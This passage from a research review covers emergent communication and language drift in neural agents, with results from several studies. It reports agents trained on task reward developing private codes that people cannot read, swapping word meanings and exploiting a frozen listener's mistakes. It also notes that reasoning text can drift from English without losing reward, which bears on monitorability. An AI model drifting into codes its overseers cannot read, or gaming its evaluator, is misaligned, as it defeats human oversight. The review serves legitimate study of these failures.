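The same method scored 5.7 BLEU on translating Chinese captions into English, although it had fewer captions to learn from. The low scores for the agents' messages therefore reflect the difficulty of translating this way as well as the strangeness of the language. Human captions have a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations closed a little under 30% of the gap in CLIP score between random messages and human captions.

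Levy and colleagues found that the translations usually captured the main theme of a photograph but not its details. Sometimes the translations added things that were not there, such as "and a mouse" at the end of an otherwise reasonable description. The researchers suspect the system was padding its sentences to the usual length of a caption. This could mislead readers, because a fluent English sentence doesn't show which parts came from the agent's message.

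The supercategory game produced the most varied messages and the worst translations, although the researchers had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. Agents in the category game used the fewest symbols, perhaps because they were describing low-level features such as camera angle or object size. If so, BLEU may underrate the translations from that game, since human captions rarely mention such features.

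The researchers suggest that the inter-category game did best because it encourages agents to communicate about categories, which captions also describe. But random distractors usually come from other categories too, and translations from the game that used them scored 2.4 BLEU lower. The ranking needs more evidence because each game had only three sets of agents.

Two other results limit what a translator can do. Success on particular photographs didn't correlate between agents from different starting points, even in the same game, so each pair seems to have developed its own language and would need its own translator. At most 7% of the messages for test photographs were new, so the agents mostly reused messages from training, and the translator may have learned more about whole messages than about rules for composing them.

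People can also use a decoded protocol to talk to the agents. In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) trained a guide agent to direct other agents around a simulated environment. They worked out which symbols went with which actions and observations, then successfully instructed the agents in that language. This is probably much easier with a small set of actions than with photographs, where a symbol may express a comparison that no one has thought to look for.

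### New learners and larger populations

Two agents that never meet anyone else don't need a language that outsiders can learn. New speakers have to learn human languages in every generation, which may be one reason these languages are compositional.

Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) froze successful speakers and trained new listeners to understand them. The more compositional the code, the faster the listeners learned it. The correlation was 0.87 for listeners of the original design and 0.35 for those of a different design. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) uses hand-made codes to dispute that learning speed depends on compositionality, so the advantage may not hold for every task.

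Galke and Raviv describe more direct evidence from experiments in which adults learned artificial languages better and faster when the languages were more compositional. People who had never talked to each other also extended the more compositional languages to new meanings in the same way. Small neural networks and the language model GPT-3 showed a similar pattern, so a change that makes a protocol easier for new agents to learn has a good chance of making it easier for people.

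According to Galke and Raviv, the most reliable way to produce such protocols is to periodically reset some of the agents' weights, so that others must keep teaching beginners. Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, did this with 16 speakers and 16 listeners, replacing a quarter of each group every 5,000 training steps. The languages improved further when the researchers replaced the worst agents with variations on the best agents' designs instead of ordinary beginners. But what is easy to learn depends on the learner, and selecting for better network designs need not favour languages that suit people.

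Teaching a language to beginners is not enough by itself to make it compositional, because the easiest language to learn would have one word for everything. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that compositionality requires both a pressure to keep meanings distinct and a pressure to keep the language learnable. How often each meaning occurs also matters. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) simulated a language passing between generations when some meanings were much more common than others. When they made individual parts of meanings common or rare, instead of whole meanings, the language failed to pass on, even though learners reliably picked up the most frequent elements.

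Larger human communities tend to have more regular languages. One explanation is that nobody can remember a separate vocabulary for every acquaintance. Neural networks have enough capacity to store one for each partner, and Galke and Raviv report that larger populations of agents do not by themselves develop more compositional protocols. Shrinking the networks doesn't solve the problem, because spare capacity is part of what lets them learn at all. Larger populations did help when agents learned at different speeds, or when researchers tied each agent's speaking to its listening.

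*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that it matters whether agents both speak and listen. Ten agents played a referential game in which the speaker sent a single symbol to identify a target among ten COCO photographs. After each round, the listener learned to interpret the symbol and, in the full version, to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same target and distractors.

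| Population | Success | Agreement | Symbols that make up 95% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents speak and listen, with imitation | 96.5% | 81.9% | 33 |
| Agents speak and listen, without imitation | 97.9% | 66.5% | 78 |
| Half only speak, half only listen | 82.6% | 10.1% | 58 |

When roles were fixed, the listeners learned each speaker's own vocabulary. On an easier set of photographs, such a population succeeded 98% of the time, though agreement was less than 2%. When agents took both roles, agreement on that set was 91–92% in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. In a game with colours, stronger imitation raised agreement and cut the number of rounds a new listener needed to learn the language from about 10,000 to under 5,000.

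A person joining such a population would have to learn one vocabulary instead of one for each speaker. They would still need the words explained, because the agents had agreed on them only among themselves. In a game with photographs of celebrities, one symbol went with smiling, young, blond faces and another with older, grey-haired men. A person could learn these meanings from examples, but couldn't combine the two symbols to describe a smiling man with grey hair, because each message was a single symbol.

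## Why does a protocol that starts as English drift away from it?

Researchers can teach agents English before they play so that the agents don't have to invent a language, but the agents tend to lose their English as they train on a task reward. This is called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from earlier experiments. In structural drift, sentences lose their grammar, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change their meaning, so that "an old teaching" means "an old man". A third kind, pragmatic drift, affects how a listener interprets a message, and matters most when the listener is a person.

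### Why the reward does not protect English

Agents can swap the meanings of English words as freely as those of arbitrary symbols. If the speaker swaps "child" and "punk" in every message and the listener swaps them back, they earn the same reward as before.

Agents that begin with English drift away from it because they make mistakes on the new task, and each training step moves the speaker's weights in whatever direction seems to raise the reward. Some of these changes improve the speaker's English, while others only suit this particular listener. The listener is learning too, so it gets better at interpreting whatever the speaker sends, including errors, and nothing in the reward pushes the speaker back toward English.

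Sullivan and Koller prove a general version of this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. If only the answer earns a reward, the text before it can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. Training on a fixed set of examples keeps drift below a finite limit, because each step must make the examples at least as probable as before. The proof shows only that the reward allows drift, so a model may still stay close to English if that is the easiest way to succeed.

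### From French to German by way of English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game in which they could measure drift directly. One round goes like this:

1. The speaker receives a French image caption and translates it into English.
2. The listener receives only the English message and translates it into German.
3. The computer checks what probability the listener gave to a human German translation of the caption.

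The speaker's reward is the logarithm of that probability:

R = log *p*(German caption | English message)

Both agents had already learned to translate by training on a collection of TED talks, so their messages began as English. They then played the game with captions from Multi30k. The speaker learned through REINFORCE, and the listener through ordinary training on the German captions. Neither received the human English captions, which the researchers kept to measure drift. The BLEU score for the German measures how well the agents do their task, and a falling score for the English means that their messages are drifting.

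German BLEU rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while English BLEU fell from 27.2 to 12.4. When the researchers froze the speaker and trained only the listener, German BLEU still reached 22.4. About three quarters of the improvement therefore required no drift, and the last 2.1 points of German came with a loss of 14.8 points of English.

### "Punk" for "child"

One French caption describes a child sitting on a rock. The speaker's English message was "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", but the listener still produced a perfect German translation from it, with "kind" (child) and "felsen" (rock). The speaker used "punk" for 15 of the 35 captions whose human English version contained "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the agents must have made the connection while playing.

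Lee and colleagues don't trace how the swap began, but the training rules allow a route like this:

1. The speaker draws its words at random from its probabilities, so it occasionally sends "punk" where it would normally send "child".
2. The listener trains on the message together with the correct German caption, which makes it more likely to read "punk" as "Kind" in future.
3. "Punk" now costs the speaker less reward. If the rest of a message happens to work well, REINFORCE makes all its words more probable, including "punk".
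4. The speaker sends "punk" more often, which gives the listener more practice at reading it.

Once the listener reads both words equally well, the reward no longer favours "child". Lu and colleagues observed this kind of replacement in a toy game where each property of an object had its own word. For one property, the correct word was the most probable at first, but another word slowly overtook it.

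The messages also become less grammatical. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the speaker's message ended in "table table table table table table" and did not contain the word "man". The listener still wrote a fluent German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. The speaker repeated words because it had no incentive to end its messages. The researchers had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence, and the speaker kept adding words until it reached the cap.

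The private code sometimes failed even between the agents. A child eating a snack at a table was again described as a "punk" in English, and then as a child reading a book in German.

### Rewarding better English

To counter the drift, Lee and colleagues added two terms to the speaker's reward:

R = log *p*(German caption | message) + β₁ log *p*(message) + β₂ log *p*(image | message)

The second term comes from a language model, a network trained to predict text, and is higher for messages that resemble fluent English. The third comes from an image-retrieval model, trained to match captions with photographs, and is higher when the English message fits the photograph that the French caption describes. The agents never receive this photograph. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts.

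The researchers tried language models trained on different texts, with and without the image term. These are the BLEU scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Language model's training text | English, no images | English, with images | German, no images | German, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 12.4 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Wikipedia (WikiText103) | 21.6 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
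| COCO captions | 25.1 | 26.2 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.9 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 27.8 |
| All three | 23.6 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 28.1 |

The Wikipedia model restored 9.3 of the 14.8 points of English that the agents had lost, and COCO captions with images restored 13.9. Images without a language model restored only 1.8.

The German improved along with the English, so the drift can't be explained by English being a poor code for the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by confining the agents to a more stable language. This is consistent with another of Sullivan and Koller's theorems, which states that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem concerns the best possible model, and these agents were far from that, given that a translator trained directly from French to German scored 30.7.

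### Images or captions?

Lee and colleagues conclude that visual grounding is needed to preserve meaning, but part of the benefit may have a simpler explanation, since the right kind of text helped more than images did. In their table, the Wikipedia model with images scored 23.7 on English, while the models trained on captions scored about 25 without images.

Adding the image term to the Wikipedia model also brought in information about how people describe photographs like the game's, which may be part of why it worked. The term's retrieval model learned from Flickr30k captions, and the game's dataset extends Flickr30k with German sentences, according to *Multi30K* (2016).

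When the language model had also learned from Flickr30k, both versions drew on the same captions, and the image term still added 1.1 points to the English score. That is a better estimate of what the images contributed than the 2.0 points they added to the Wikipedia model. A stricter test would train the retrieval model on captions paired with the wrong photographs, which would keep the text but remove the grounding.

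The researchers wanted images because a language model measures only how plausible a message is as English. In their illustration, agents that need to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion" could score well with a sentence about democracy. In the game, the speaker with only a language model wrote about an old man "in a jacket" and left out that the jacket was black, which didn't make the sentence less fluent.

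Their word counts support this argument. They checked how often the speaker produced a word that appeared in the human English translation, using sentences from TED talks:

| Reward | Determiners, such as "the" | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| With language model | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| With language model and images | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

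The language model restored determiners but hardly any nouns or verbs, and it made the loss of adjectives worse. The image term reduced the loss of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Familiarity with captions is a less convincing explanation here, because these sentences were not captions. The researchers also found no swaps like "punk" for "child" when they used the language model and image terms together.

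They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems sentence by sentence, to check that the difference in English BLEU was not due to chance. For each language model, with and without images, they took the run with the median German score and repeated the test on random resamples of the test set. The difference was significant every time (*p* < 0.02).

This shows that particular pairs of trained models differed, but not how reliably the difference would reappear in new training runs. The English scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.9 points across runs, about as much as the images added. All four language models improved, which is reassuring, but three runs of each are few for an effect this small.

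### Penalties for leaving a language model

Havrylov and Titov had already used a language model in 2017, through a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *q*(*m*) is the probability that the speaker sends message *m* for a given image, and *p*(*m*) is the language model's probability for the same message, the penalty is

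KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*m*) log [*q*(*m*) / *p*(*m*)]

The penalty is zero when the speaker and the language model have the same distribution over messages, and it grows as the speaker favours messages to which the language model assigns low probability. Suppose the model gives "a child sitting on a rock" and "a dog sitting on a rock" the same probability, and the version with "punk" a hundredth of that. The penalty discourages "punk" but treats "child" and "dog" alike.

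Havrylov and Titov's agents started without any language, so the penalty had to move them towards English rather than keep them from drifting away from it. With 127 distractors, it reduced their success rate from 95.7% to 52.5%. A separate listener trained on human captions also scored 52.5%, so the penalised messages worked about as well for their listener as real captions did for the other.

The messages also became somewhat more like English in structure. Havrylov and Titov removed one word at a time and recorded the largest drop in the probability of the target image. This drop averaged 0.19 without the penalty, 0.26 with it and 0.29 for human captions, in which a few nouns and adjectives convey much of the meaning.

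A more direct remedy was to train a speaker on captions for a quarter of the images while it played the game with the rest. Its captions scored almost the same as those of a speaker that had never played (both had a BLEU of 19.5), so the game neither damaged nor improved the captions.

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues found that a KL penalty made both the English and the German worse than no constraint. One part of the penalty favours probable English, and the other favours variety in the speaker's messages. They attributed the worse results to the second part, because variety encourages drift. When they removed it, which left something close to Lee and colleagues' language-model term, both scores were better than with unconstrained training.

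Developers of language models now often use a KL penalty with a different reference. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives the objective as

maximise E[*r*(*y*, *x*)] − β KL(π(· | *x*) ‖ π₀(· | *x*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the model's reply, *r* the reward and π the model being trained. The reference π₀ is usually the same model before this training. Because π₀ receives the same prompt, a penalty for departing from it can discourage changes of meaning as well as bad English. In the translation game, π₀ would be the original French-to-English translator, which would rarely translate "enfant" as "punk".

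For a fixed reward, the best possible model under the penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*/β). When two replies earn the same reward, the penalty therefore preserves the original translator's preference between them. If the original translator gives "child" a probability of 0.9 and "punk" 0.0001, "child" stays 9,000 times as probable. "Punk" becomes more probable only if its reward is higher by more than about 9.1 × β.

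It may also limit useful changes. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* cites several studies in which models did better without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) attributes the problem to the fixed reference, and reports higher rewards with a constraint that tightens when the model's outputs get worse and relaxes when they improve.

### English first, and again later

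Another remedy is to keep training on human examples. Lowe and colleagues call the combination of human examples and self-play "supervised self-play", which covers the methods of both the label study and the caption study. They found that agents learned a target language best when they used all the available human examples before they began to play. They give three reasons why the reverse order does worse:

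- Agents that start from nothing may never find a working protocol.
- If they do find one, it is usually too different from human language to be a useful starting point.
- Later training on human examples clashes with the words that the agents have already invented, as in the toy game with ten words.

The clash remained even when the researchers replaced the agents' invented languages with artificial ones that had the same structure as the target and differed only in words and word order. Agents that started from these languages still needed three times as many human examples to reach 95% accuracy.

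In a game with photographs, agents that first learned from English captions and then only played the game did much worse than agents that kept alternating between captions and play. Freezing the speaker during part of training helped slightly, probably by reducing drift, but the differences between the alternating schedules were small.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues looked for a method that would not need the human examples again. Seeded iterated learning borrows from theories of how languages change as each generation learns from the last:

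1. The researchers copy a speaker that has learned English, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. The teacher plays the game with a listener for a few thousand steps and begins to drift.
3. The teacher produces messages for many inputs, and the student trains briefly to imitate them.
4. The listener adapts to the student, which becomes the starting point for the next teacher.

By design, the student imitates the teacher only briefly, so it should learn the teacher's regular habits before its oddities and inherit the improvements without much of the drift. Consistent with this, a separate language model rated the student's English as more probable than the teacher's in most rounds.

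Lu and colleagues tested the method on the French–English–German game. They also measured how often an image-retrieval model could find the right photograph among 20 from the English message, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time:

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Game only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Game only, message length capped | 23.4 | 26.9 | 18.9% |
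| Game and human examples, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Game and human examples, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Game and human examples, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

These agents used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, so drift can happen without REINFORCE. With the same cap on length, their English fell by only 6 points, compared with nearly 15 in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The noise of REINFORCE may have made the earlier drift worse. The bonus that Lee and colleagues gave the speaker for varying its output may have done so too.

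Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English score at its starting level. But using human examples with a weight of 1 worked almost as well on German and slightly better on the other two measures, so the advantage is modest. When 22 people compared pairs of English translations, they clearly preferred both methods to unconstrained training but showed no significant preference between the two.

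Individual sentences can degrade even when the average is stable. Agents trained with seeded iterated learning described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues observed that rare words still drifted.

The method also has to continue for as long as the agents play. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and let ordinary training continue, the English score immediately began to drop sharply, while the German score kept improving. The game therefore constantly pushes agents away from English, even those that have kept it for a long time.

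Human examples can also fail to prevent drift late in training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found that the English of agents trained on both the game and human examples suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the examples more weight only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but speakers trained this way gave lower probabilities to real human translations. Lu and colleagues then combined the methods, training each teacher on human examples as well as the game. This prevented the collapse and gave the highest English score, although the speakers still predicted human translations less well than those trained directly on the examples.

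At the point of collapse, the game and the human examples had started to push the speaker's weights in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because the human examples came from TED talks while the game used image captions. That would fit Lee and colleagues' results, in which language models trained on captions preserved the agents' English better than one trained on Wikipedia.

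## Do people understand the messages that the agents understand?

BLEU scores and word counts measure how far a message has moved from English, but not whether a person could act on it. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this more directly in the label study by putting people in the listener's place. Their *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) compared 14 speakers, some of which had never played the game. People understood the best speaker about as well as they understood carefully chosen human captions, but they got no information from the messages of a speaker trained only on the game.

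### Scenes with Mike and Jenny

The images came from a collection called Abstract Scenes. In *Bringing Semantics Into Focus Using Visual Abstraction*, Zitnick and Parikh (2013) asked online workers to build pictures of two children playing outdoors from 80 pieces of clip art. Other workers described each picture in a sentence or two, and could call the children Mike and Jenny. A third group built ten new scenes from each description without seeing the original. This produced 10,020 scenes, many with similar content but different details.

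Lazaridou and colleagues preferred these scenes to photographs because different captions of a photograph often describe the same main feature. The captions of one Abstract Scenes picture include both "Jenny is scared of the bear" and "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire". A speaker can therefore choose between several true descriptions, some of which will help the listener more than others.

The game has one distractor, which the speaker also sees, and a wrong choice earns −1 instead of 0. The researchers prepared 1,000 easy and 1,000 difficult pairs of images for testing. In the difficult pairs, the distractor was more similar to the target.

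They first checked how much the choice of caption affects people's success. One person sent another an existing human caption of the target, chosen either at random or after looking at the distractor. Looking at the distractor first raised success from 92% to 100% on easy pairs and from 81% to 97% on difficult ones. Each figure comes from only 50 games, but even a system that captions as well as a person seems to have a lot of room to improve on difficult pairs by considering the distractor.

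### Joint and fixed listeners

A joint listener learns alongside the speaker, as in most emergent communication research. The researchers train a fixed listener on human captions beforehand, then freeze it. To select helpful captions for this training, they chose whichever of the target's captions shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, allowing for length.

Either a joint listener or a fixed one can supply the reward. A joint listener can learn new meanings for words, as the listener in the translation game did with "punk". Because a fixed listener can't, the speaker gets more reward by using words as that listener already understands them.

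### How the speakers learned

The researchers compared five ways of training a speaker:

- **Game only.** The speaker sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100 that have no meaning at first, and learns through REINFORCE.
- **Captioning only.** The speaker learns to reproduce human captions of the target and ignores the distractor. The "greedy" version takes the most probable word at each step. The "sampling" version draws 20 captions and sends the most probable one.
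- **Reward fine-tuning.** A captioning speaker continues to train on the game reward, with or without a KL penalty.
- **Multi-task training.** The speaker learns from the game and the captions at the same time. Its loss is *L*(game) + λ*L*(captions), with λ set to 0.1 or 1.
- **Reranking.** The researchers freeze a captioning speaker and draw 20 captions from it. A separate part, the reranker, learns from the game which of them to send.

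A reranker can't change what words mean to the captioning speaker, because the game reward doesn't update that speaker's weights. The reranker's task is also easier, since it chooses among 20 complete sentences, while a fine-tuned speaker chooses among 2,685 words at every step.

The "noisy channel" reranker gives each caption *s* the score

*p*(target | *s*, both images) × *p*(*s* | target)

The left factor is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after receiving *s*. The right factor is the probability the captioning speaker gives to *s*.

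Suppose Mike wears a hat in both pictures, but Jenny has a ball only in the target. The captioning speaker gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny has a ball" 0.4. If the estimated chances of a correct choice are 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying them by these probabilities gives scores of 0.30 and 0.36. The reranker therefore picks the caption about the ball, although the captioning speaker alone would pick the one about the hat.

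The "product of experts" reranker also multiplies two factors, but it rates each caption directly against the pair of images instead of estimating what a listener would choose. One version leaves out the captioning speaker's probability.

### Success with people

The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each speaker on the difficult pairs. All the speakers that learned from the game in this table trained with a joint listener:

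| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 98% | not reported | 50% |
| Captioning only, greedy | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioning only, sampling | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Reward fine-tuning, no penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Product of experts, without caption probability | 92% | 81% | 81% |
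| Product of experts, with caption probability | 91% | 83% | 78% |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Human caption, chosen at random | 74% | 72% | 81% |
| Human caption, chosen by the word-overlap rule | 73% | 82% | 87% |

The game-only speaker had the highest success with its joint listener and the lowest with people, who could only guess. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues had already found a similar mismatch in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017). The agent they tested answered questions about an image, and self-play with another program did not significantly improve its results with people.

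With multi-task training, which both the label study and the caption study used, the joint listener scored 13 to 17 points higher than with greedy captioning, but people scored 7 to 9 points lower.

If the 400 judgements for each speaker are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But showing the messages in different sessions may have affected the result. People saw the multi-task messages in the same session as those from reward fine-tuning, some of which were barely English, and the captioning messages in another session with those from the rerankers. The researchers tested whether speakers did significantly better than greedy captioning, but do not report testing whether any did worse.

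The fixed listener, whose results do not depend on the sessions, also did worse with the multi-task speakers than with the captioning speakers, though by only 2 to 8 points. The study used one collection of clip art and doesn't report how results varied between training runs. It is fairly good evidence that playing the game did not make multi-task speakers more useful to people, and weaker evidence that it made them less useful. The result may not apply to the label study's speaker, which sent single words, or to the caption study's speaker, which never saw the distractor.

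The noisy channel reranker did significantly better with people than greedy captioning, and almost matched human captions chosen by the word-overlap rule. When the rerankers chose from human captions, people's success rose to 88% with the noisy channel and 93% with the product of experts. The game can therefore teach a speaker something that helps people, at least when the game affects only which ready-made sentence the speaker chooses.

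The method depends on finding a useful sentence among the 20 candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do badly with a general language model, whose sentences might not fit the situation at all.

### Measuring the three kinds of drift

To explain these results, the researchers measured structural, semantic and pragmatic drift separately. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, later adopted this classification.

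The measure of **structural drift** is log *p*(*m*), the log probability that a language model gives the message. The speaker fine-tuned on reward without a penalty drifted furthest. It described one scene as "it is camping camping", followed by many more repetitions.

A product of experts speaker showed **semantic drift** when it sent "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground. The researchers measure this drift with log *p*(*m* | *i*), the log probability of the message *m* under a model that also receives the target image *i*. They also count how many of the message's words and three-word sequences appear in human captions of the target.

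**Pragmatic drift** is a difference between how a person interprets a message and how the speaker expects the listener to interpret it. The researchers estimate it by subtracting people's success from the joint listener's.

Lower values in the two middle columns mean more drift. The last column follows from the success rates above:

| Speaker | Structural: log *p*(*m*) | Semantic: log *p*(*m* \| *i*) | Pragmatic: joint listener minus people |
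|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only, greedy | −8.6 | −7.7 | −1 point |
| Reward fine-tuning, no penalty | −442.0 | −279.6 | 20 points |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 10 points |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | −18.1 | −19.7 | 23 points |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | −10.7 | −10.6 | 21 points |
| Product of experts, without caption probability | −10.2 | −8.8 | 11 points |
| Noisy channel | −10.0 | −8.6 | −3 points |

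Giving captions more weight in multi-task training made the messages much more like English and improved their fit with the image, but people's success did not improve (71% with the lower weight, 69% with the higher).

The noisy channel speaker scored slightly worse than greedy captioning on both language measures, although people understood it better. Neither measure accounts for the distractor, so an unusual caption counts as drift even if it lets the listener choose correctly.

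The gap between the joint listener and people is also only a rough measure of pragmatic drift, because bad grammar and wrong words can widen it. The gap depends, too, on how well the joint listener understands ordinary English. Joint listeners did 7 points worse than people on randomly chosen human captions, so a weak listener can hide some drift.

### "Mike has a hat"

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether agents could develop private meanings even when every message was good English and true of the target. They had the product-of-experts reranker choose from human captions of the target. This ruled out structural and semantic drift, since the agents could not alter a sentence or send a false one, unless the caption itself was mistaken.

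They then used the joint reward to train more and more of the system. At first, they froze both agents' vision networks and trained only the speaker's reranker and the joint listener's other layers. Next, they also trained the speaker's vision network, and finally the listener's.

| What the game reward trained | Joint listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
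| Reranker and speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Reranker and both vision networks | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was the target, but the joint listener picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the agents might have taken the sentence to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or that the target was the darker picture.

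Such a code is possible because the choice of sentence can carry information. If the target has five captions, choosing one can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and identifying one of two images takes only one bit. For example, the agents could use captions about Mike for darker targets and captions about Jenny for brighter ones, regardless of what else the captions describe. Training the vision networks probably makes this easier, because both agents can learn to detect details that nobody would mention in a caption.

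The experiment clearly shows that a joint listener's success can rise without any benefit to people. It is less certain that people did worse. If the 92% and 88% figures also come from 400 judgements each, the fall between them is slightly less than two standard errors. Even at 88%, people did better than with randomly chosen human captions, so most of what the reranker had learned was still useful to them.

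People also develop private conventions, which psychologists call "conceptual pacts", but they usually form them with the partner they are talking to. The participants here had no part in forming the agents' conventions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared trained partners with outside readers of English descriptions of a language model's internal activity, and found private conventions in one of two systems.

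### Training with a frozen listener

Freezing the listener prevents it from joining in a pact. The fixed listener's results also predicted human success significantly, unlike those of the joint listeners. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four speakers with the fixed listener supplying the reward:

| Speaker | Fixed listener, before → after | People, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 77% → 81% | 69% → 75% |
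| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 71% → 80% | 71% → 68% |
| Product of experts, without caption probability | 81% → 93% | 81% → 86% |
| Noisy channel | 84% → 88% | 86% → 87% |

"Before" means trained with a joint listener, and "after" means trained with the fixed one. The noisy channel speaker reached 87% with people, the best result for a speaker that wrote its own captions. But it had reached 86% when trained with a joint listener, so most of its success came from the reranker. Reward fine-tuning and the product of experts gained more from the fixed listener, while the multi-task speaker lost 3 points with people.

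The fixed listener also became a less reliable guide to how well people understood the messages once speakers were trained to improve its success. With the multi-task speaker, the listener and people had both succeeded 71% of the time, but after this training the listener's success rate was 12 points higher than people's. With the product of experts, a similar match at 81% became a gap of 7 points. Speakers could still learn the listener's mistakes even though it couldn't adapt to them.

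With a larger vocabulary, this can make messages useless to anyone else. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained speakers with frozen listeners that had learned from captions of coloured shapes. The listener had to pick one of three images. The researchers tested each speaker in new games, both with the listener it had trained with and with another listener trained separately:

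| Words or word parts available | Listener used in training | Separate listener |
|---|---|---|
| 15, all from the captions | 90% | 80% |
| About 51,000 | 94% | 36% |

Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. With the large vocabulary, only 1% of the words the speaker sent were from the captions' vocabulary. The listener had never seen most of the other words but still responded to them confidently, and the speaker learned which ones happened to make it choose correctly.

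Wang and colleagues then trained the speaker with up to 30 listeners at once, averaging their probabilities. These listeners had learned from different data, so they tended to agree about familiar messages and disagree about strange ones. The gap between the training listeners and listeners not used in training closed as the number of training listeners grew. With 30 listeners, about 48% of the message came from the captions' vocabulary. The researchers did not test the speakers with people.

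Rerankers have less opportunity to exploit a listener this way, because they can send only messages that the captioning speaker proposes. That may help explain why they did well with people.

### Better listeners, and what they still miss

A listener that has learned from much more human language should be harder to mislead. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) had already used an image-retrieval model to reward captions. This helped people identify the right image, though strong rewards made the captions seem less fluent. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used a frozen copy of CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images with text, as the listener. A captioning system was trained to help CLIP find a photograph among 100, and people then used the captions to find the target among ten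 similar images.

People succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original system's captions, 47.6% with its captions after the training, and 42.8% with the human captions. The training made the system's captions less like the human ones, but this change was useful. The human captions came from text attached to images on websites, which often describes little of what an image shows. For one picture, the human caption was "digital art selected for the #", while the trained system wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

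CLIP can also find information in English sentences that people can't, even without training on a game. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) gave CLIP and people captions from an existing system and asked them to identify the matching frame among ten from the same video scene. The researchers selected the test so that CLIP would succeed 50% of the time with these captions. People succeeded 12.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With human captions, people succeeded 54.3% of the time and CLIP only 16.3%.

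The captioning system and the retrieval system both used CLIP to process images, which may have helped them communicate. The researchers tested only this pair, on one dataset, and could not explain how the captions helped. But the result means a gap between machine and human listeners need not come from a convention formed during training.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tested whether people could click on the right object in a photograph using a description from Molmo, a more recent vision-language model. Training Molmo with a frozen copy of itself as the listener raised people's success from 75.2% to 86.0% and lengthened the average description from 15.4 words to 18.1. People succeeded 92.5% of the time with human descriptions, which averaged 3.4 words.

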